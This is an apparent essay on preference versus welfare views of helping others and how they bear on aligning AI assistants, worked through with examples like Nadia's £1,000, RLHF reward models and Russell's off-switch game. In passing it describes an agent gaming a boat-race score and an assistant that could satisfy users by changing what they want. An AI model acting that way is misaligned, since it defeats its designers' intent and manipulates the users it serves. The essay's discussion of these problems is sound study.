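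In another of his cases, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. You can give them five units each or give nine to Sally alone. If you think welfare is pleasure, you give them five each, because that adds up to ten. But both of them wanted Sally to have the nine, and would still have wanted that after thinking carefully, so only you prefer the option you chose.

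Carlsmith thinks that help of this kind fails a version of the golden rule, and cites *The golden rule*, a 2014 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on his blog, *Rational Altruist*. Christiano writes that the maxim "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" captures most of his moral intuitions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* applies the rule to preferences: if I would want others to satisfy my preferences, and not always to make me happier, then the nicest way to treat them is to do the same.

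The argument works best for people like Carlsmith, who would rather others promoted what they care about than their welfare. Someone who would want her friends to put her health ahead of her causes could follow the same rule and put their health ahead of their causes. But she would then be giving Carlsmith something he has explicitly asked her not to give him, and it is hard to describe that as treating him the way she would want to be treated.

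The objection is more serious for people who think that nothing is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. A helper who believes in objective facts about well-being can say that pleasure is better for Bob, whatever he wants. Without such facts, a helper has only her own view of what is good for people. Carlsmith compares her to a Johnny Appleseed who plants apple trees for farmers who want cherries. The farmers may still be glad to have the apple trees, and most theories of welfare recommend things that people usually like. But people may want other things much more, or want the helper to leave them alone. Carlsmith has met people who believe they ought, in principle, to trap him in a machine that would give him pleasant experiences, even though he adamantly objects.

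### If every preference counts

The alternative is to promote whatever people would want overall if they were fully informed and had thought it through. Carlsmith finds this appealing even when the preferences seem pointless. If a man desperately wanted the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, Carlsmith would happily add a ball to make it so, though the man would never find out.

He loses his enthusiasm when he considers whose preferences to count. He imagines Clippy, an AI system that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. He would feel some sympathy for Clippy, and might make a few paperclips, if it were conscious and lay awake hoping for more. He would feel much less if it were an unconscious factory controlled by software. But a being can apparently have preferences without being conscious, so a theory on which only preferences matter can't easily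 justify the difference. And if something has preferences whenever we can predict its behavior by attributing preferences to it, even thermostats and forest fires might count.

It is also unclear how to treat the preferences of beings who don't exist yet. Suppose you could create Clippy, but could make more paperclips yourself with the same resources. Clippy would prefer you to make the paperclips, so you would satisfy her preferences best by never creating her. There are infinitely many possible agents, with every possible set of preferences, and no sensible way to satisfy them all. We could count only those who come to exist, but Clippy, once created, would still wish you had made the paperclips instead. Christiano acknowledges a related difficulty, because he extends the golden rule to people's preferences about coming into existence.

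Trying to satisfy everyone's preferences causes problems when there are enough preference-holders, even if we count only those who exist. With enough paperclip-lovers in distant star systems, we would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even though the paperclip-lovers would never know about the factories. If a machine kept producing AI systems with randomly chosen preferences, anyone trying to satisfy them all would in effect be rearranging the universe at random.

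Carlsmith's worst case involves sadists who want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. If there are enough of them, their preferences outweigh the victim's. We could exclude sadistic preferences, as Harsanyi did, but then we would again be deciding whose wishes to respect, which satisfying everyone's preferences was supposed to avoid. Carlsmith points out that the case has the same structure as one where many agents want the desert turned into paperclips and one conservationist wants it left as sand. Someone who looks only at preferences can't tell the two cases apart.

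(Preferences about preferences can also go round in circles. If every citizen of a city of saints wants only whatever the citizens' combined preferences favour, there is nothing to combine. Carlsmith doesn't think this is decisive, because similar paradoxes arise whenever we let preferences or beliefs refer to themselves.)

Carlsmith concludes that imposing one's own view of a good life to some extent is less bad than trying to act only on everyone's combined will. Someone who tries to do the latter ends up serving whatever preferences happen to exist, including ones she finds horrible, and stops promoting the things she cares about. He would rather admit that his altruism expresses his own hopes for other people, though he would still lean strongly towards helping them on their own terms. If a boy wants an Xbox and his grandmother wants to give him a guide to wildflowers, Carlsmith thinks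 she should generally buy the Xbox. He adds that we have separate reasons to respect the preferences of those we live with, since everyone benefits from peace and cooperation. In practice, the imposition is often mild, because most people are glad when others save lives or cure diseases.

Sobel's principle does well with Carlsmith's cruise, because Carlsmith would put forward the utopia. It does no better with the sadists, who could put forward the suffering in the desert. A floor of basic needs would ensure that the victim's suffering counted, but enough sadists could still outweigh that suffering unless basic needs take priority over any number of other concerns. Sobel makes only the weaker claim that basic needs always make demands on others.

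### Four ways to spend the same money

Suppose a foundation has $10,000 to spend on Ana's behalf. It could replace her broken heating before winter, pay for the piano lessons she has always wanted, protect some rain forest, or give the money to her brother, who is worse off than she is. Each option would cost the full amount. The first column lists how good each option would be for Ana herself, and the second lists the weight her extended ordering gives it.

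| Use of the money | Good for Ana | Weight in her extended ordering | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 6 | 6 | Someone promoting her basic needs |
| Piano lessons | 8 | 8 | Someone promoting her well-being |
| Rain forest | 0 | 10 | Someone promoting what she puts forward |
| Her brother | 2 | 12 | Someone promoting everything she cares about |

Ana thinks that it would be best, all things considered, for her brother to get the money. But when she learns that the foundation already takes his needs into account in deciding what to spend on him, she leaves those needs to the foundation and puts forward the forest, which nobody else will speak for. She could still have put forward her brother. The difference is that the foundation asked her, knowing that her answer would affect how his needs counted.

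If the money is Ana's share, following her choice seems better than giving her piano lessons she would trade for the forest. But when the foundation is deciding how much to give each of thousands of applicants, it has good reason to give more to people without heating than to people who care a lot about forests.

The effect of a floor depends on how much money is left after meeting it. If fixing the heating cost only $4,000, the foundation could do that and give the other $6,000 to the forest. But it costs $10,000, which leaves nothing for the forest, so Ana gets the option she ranks last. The floor therefore restricts people most when they have least, which is close to what Bruenig objected to. That may be acceptable for someone who would otherwise freeze, but it is harder to justify if Ana owns a warm coat and has thought about her choice.

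Whichever option the foundation chooses, it should use the first column to record Ana's well-being. Protecting the forest would do what she asked but would not raise her well-being.

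## What an AI system told to serve preferences should optimise

Suppose an AI assistant manages £1,000 for a user called Nadia. She needs dental treatment that would cost all of it, but she would rather give the money to famine relief. The treatment would do her 9 units of good. The donation would do her 1 unit of good, because she would feel pleased about it for a while, and her moral reasons add another 11 units to the weight she gives it.

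| Use of the £1,000 | Good for Nadia | Weight of her moral reasons | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental treatment | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Famine relief | 1 | 11 | 12 |

If the developers tell the assistant to serve Nadia's preferences, they still have to decide which column it should use. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act according to human values, disagree about this.

### Six possible targets

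Much of the debate starts from a list that Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, set out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. An AI system could follow any of six things:

- *Instructions*: what the user tells it to do.
- *Expressed intentions*: what she means by her instructions.
- *Revealed preferences*: what her behaviour shows that she prefers.
- *Informed preferences*: what she would want if she were rational and informed.
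- *Interests*: what is best for her, objectively speaking.
- *Values*: what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

Instructions are risky because a system can follow them too literally. Developers once trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. A system that understood people's intentions would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend foolish or harmful things.

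Gabriel has three objections to revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer what harms them, for instance because of an addiction. They also have preferences about how other people live, and some of these preferences are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. Informed preferences avoid mistakes that come from ignorance, but Gabriel points out that on David Hume's view a fully informed and consistent person can still have any aim, including harming herself or others.

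Nadia knows what will happen to her teeth, so both kinds of preference favour famine relief, while her interests favour the dentist. Gabriel thinks interests are a better guide than preferences in some ways, because a system that followed them wouldn't help people harm themselves. But stealing wouldn't be right just because it was in someone's interest. Interests may also leave out values such as that of the environment for its own sake, which was Ana's concern.

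He therefore favours values, which can combine a user's wishes with limits on what the system may do to other people. He says the difficulty is who chooses the values. If Nadia chooses them, the assistant gives the money away, but if her society chooses them and thinks people should look after their own health first, the assistant pays the dentist.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different approach in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. His machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, which it is initially uncertain about and learns from people's behaviour. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of the book, Russell uses "preference" as economists do, for whatever a person would rather choose, and distinguishes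 this from happiness, so Nadia's moral reasons would count.

On this approach, even a request is only evidence of what someone wants. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell gives the example of a traveller who asks for coffee at a petrol station in the desert, 250 miles from the nearest town. If there is no coffee, the machine should offer tea rather than come back with coffee ten days later.

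Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people overrule it. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others devised, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The same reasoning applies to Nadia's money. Let u be how much more she prefers the donation to the treatment. The assistant thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her moral commitment is real, in which case u = 12 − 9 = 3. There is a 20 percent chance that it has misread her and she has no such commitment, in which case u = 1 − 9 = −8. If it donates without asking, the expected gain over paying the dentist is

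0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0.8.

If it asks first, and she picks whichever option she prefers, the expected gain is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.

So the assistant should ask Nadia, at least if she is unlikely to answer wrongly. Asking keeps it from giving her money away by mistake. But it learns from her answer only which option she prefers. On Russell's definition, once it knows that u is 3, it has nothing more to learn about this choice, even though the donation will leave her 8 units worse off.

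In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposed to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", giving sadism, pride and envy as examples. This would exclude a user's wish for others to suffer but still count Nadia's wish to feed other people. Like Harsanyi's proposal to ignore antisocial preferences, it would not stop generous people from losing out.

Envy would also be hard to remove, because it is mixed up with ordinary wants. Someone who buys a bigger house than her neighbour's may want the extra rooms or may want to have more than her neighbour, and her purchase looks the same either way. Russell's list of problems that his approach still has to solve includes the preferences of "evil individuals" and *positional goods*, which people value partly because others have less.

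Giving each person a separate assistant doesn't avoid these problems. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for his *Alignment Newsletter*, explains that this would favour people who care less about others, because their assistants could use plans that a considerate person's assistant would rule out. If Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her assistant might make Ivan even later. Russell doubts that laws could prevent this, since a very capable system would find loopholes. Shah is more hopeful, because if everyone had such a system, people might still be able to detect and punish bad behaviour.

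The opposite approach is to make every assistant impartial. The assistants would then all leave to help people much worse off than their owners, so nobody would buy one. Russell calls this the "Somalia problem". An impartial assistant would probably send Nadia's money to famine relief, but it would do the same with the money of a user who wanted to see the dentist.

### What a rater's choice records

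Developers of chatbots rarely start from a complete preference ordering. A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A rater sees two answers to the same question and marks one as better. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual model assumes that if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, raters choose A with probability

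P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem. Answer A is warm, answer B is blunt, and 60 out of 100 raters choose A. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The 60 raters may have chosen A because they thought it would be more useful to them if they had written the poem, because they thought it was kinder to the poet, or because they liked the poem and thought A was more honest. The difference is 0.41 in every case, so the reason can't be recovered from the scores.

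The reason raters prefer an answer matters when the chatbot gets a new question. If a user describes a worrying lump and asks whether it is serious, a chatbot that has learned to be comforting may reassure her, whereas one that has learned to be honest will tell her to see a doctor. Developers can partly separate these motives by collecting comparisons in which the kinder answer is less honest. This would show how much weight raters give to honesty on average, but not whether they want it for their own benefit or think chatbots owe it to people.

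*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a superficial preference. If 60 raters find a joke slightly funnier than the alternative and 40 think it degrades people, the joke wins 60 to 40.

Raters may not even be stating their own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually ask raters how well an answer meets some standard, such as following the user's instructions. A rater can truthfully mark an answer as better by that standard and still not want to receive it. The scores then measure neither her well-being nor her all-things-considered preferences.

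The wording of the question therefore makes a large difference. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are reasonable evidence about their immediate welfare, but the same people might say no if the developers asked whether the chatbot ought to generate such stories, all things considered.

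Developers who combine many people's answers need to know which kind of answer they have. To justify adding the answers up, AI researchers often cite a theorem of Harsanyi's. By this theorem, if everyone shares the same beliefs, both they and the system satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the system respects unanimous preferences, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this applies most naturally to *welfare preferences*, which leave out concern for others. If developers put Nadia's extended scores into the sum, they would double-count the hunger of famine victims.

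### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. We can know that Nadia prefers famine relief without knowing why. If she wants to give because people are starving, she may keep the money once the famine ends. If she promised her father to give £1,000 to charity every year, she will look for another charity. A system that has learned only her ranking can't predict what she will do when the famine ends.

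Promises are also difficult to represent in the standard mathematics. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state of the world s and action a, and the total reward is the sum over time:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T).

R can penalise Mara's presence in her client's office at four o'clock only if the description of that moment includes the promise she made last week. Designers can add the promise, but they have to know in advance that promises matter.

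Representing preferences with a single number also requires them to be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always rank staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, against moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

They suggest modelling decisions in three steps. A person first rates her options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and finally decides. In Nadia's case, the first step would rate the treatment highly for health and the donation highly for compassion. The second would produce the scores of 9 and 12. A system that kept the ratings from the first step could identify compassion as the source of most of the 12.

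Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants. It helps her make hard choices without making them for her, respects her values even when they conflict with a passing request, and may refuse to harm other people. It still has to learn her preferences, but as information it needs to help her.

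This seems a better description of what people want from an assistant than maximising a score. It probably implies that the assistant should tell Nadia what could happen to her teeth and then do as she decides. But a good accountant would make the donation without comment, while a good friend might spend an evening trying to talk her out of it. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle which of them the software should resemble.

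In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from AI systems to the institutions around them, such as companies and markets. They object that preference rankings mix people's values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Economists can exclude choices driven by addiction, or correct for missing information, but they must then decide which influences distort a choice and how much information is enough.

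Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which are structured records of what people value, including how they justify it. In one method they describe, a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether the response was kind or supportive. Asking them to choose between recommending the abortion and recommending that she keep the baby would have divided them, and an open question might have produced slogans.

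Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their distinction between values and other influences also isn't the one we need to measure well-being. Health and compassion are both values, so a thick model of Nadia would include both, but it wouldn't follow that acting on her compassion was good for her. The model would at least represent the two separately, so someone could ask her about each.

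### Proposals from 2026

Later papers develop these criticisms. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the usual training methods treat preferences as the same for everyone and unchanging. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels, and that it is unclear which level an AI system should treat as authoritative. It also argues that people form some of their preferences through interacting with AI. A system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences can succeed by changing what people want. For example, an assistant could fully satisfy Nadia's preferences by persuading her to stop caring about the famine or her teeth.

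*Positive Alignment* (2026) emphasises the gap between preferences and well-being. Users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, and a system that aimed at well-being would probably serve them better. But Nadia would make the same generous choice after thinking about it for a month, and she isn't giving in to temptation. Developers who want a system to correct for short-sighted preferences also need to stop it from treating generosity as a mistake.

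*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues against aligning AI with people's combined preferences, because even coherent preferences can lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that systems aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to different people's values only within those limits. The limits would rule out helping a user commit fraud, but they wouldn't determine how to use Nadia's £1,000, since both uses are legal and the assistant can be honest about either.

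### What developers say they are aiming at

In 2022, OpenAI researchers said they had used human feedback to align GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". Many developers have since adopted the goal of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* suggests that "helpful" refers to usefulness, "harmless" to moral norms, and "honest" to something in between. This partly separates the user's benefit from moral limits, but "helpful" can still mean either doing what a user wants or doing what is good for her.

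Some developers also write longer sets of principles. Edelman and colleagues discuss two examples, OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. They worry that such texts don't define how the principles relate to one another. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to be helpful could follow the student's wish and supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or compromise by explaining the ideas without giving the answers. A developer could include both wishes and well-being in its principles, but it would still need to specify which takes priority when they conflict.

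### What the assistant does with the money

If the assistant optimises Nadia's extended ordering, it sends the £1,000 to famine relief. She wants this, but the assistant would be wrong to report that she is now 3 units better off. The larger problem is that if famine relief matters more to her than her teeth, it probably matters more than her holiday and her new laptop as well, so the assistant would have reason to give that money away too. Nadia may think of giving as something she is free to do from time to time, and that kind of permission is hard to represent in a single ranking.

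If the assistant optimises her welfare, it pays the dentist and she is 8 units better off than if it had donated the money. But the money is hers, and she had made an informed decision to donate it. The same objective would give the assistant a reason to cancel her monthly donations and hide charity appeals from her whenever giving would make her worse off overall.

The third option is to let Nadia say which of her concerns the assistant should count, as Sobel's autonomy principle suggests. She might tell it to count the famine, and it would make the donation. Or she might say, "Use this account for my health, and I'll decide about charity myself." The assistant would then pay the dentist, although she still ranks the donation higher. This gives her more control than either of the other two.

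It also depends heavily on how the assistant asks the question. An assistant that describes the famine in detail and mentions her teeth in passing will probably get a different answer from one that does the reverse, and either could claim to have followed her wishes. She may also never ask for anything for herself. A floor of basic needs would protect her from this but, as with Ana's heating, it could leave her no say over the money.

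Since it is her money, the assistant should probably tell her plainly what she risks by delaying the treatment, ask what she wants, and do that. Asking once is enough if the tooth can wait a few months, but if an infection could spread to her jaw, the assistant should check again before sending the money, as it would before any other payment she might badly regret.
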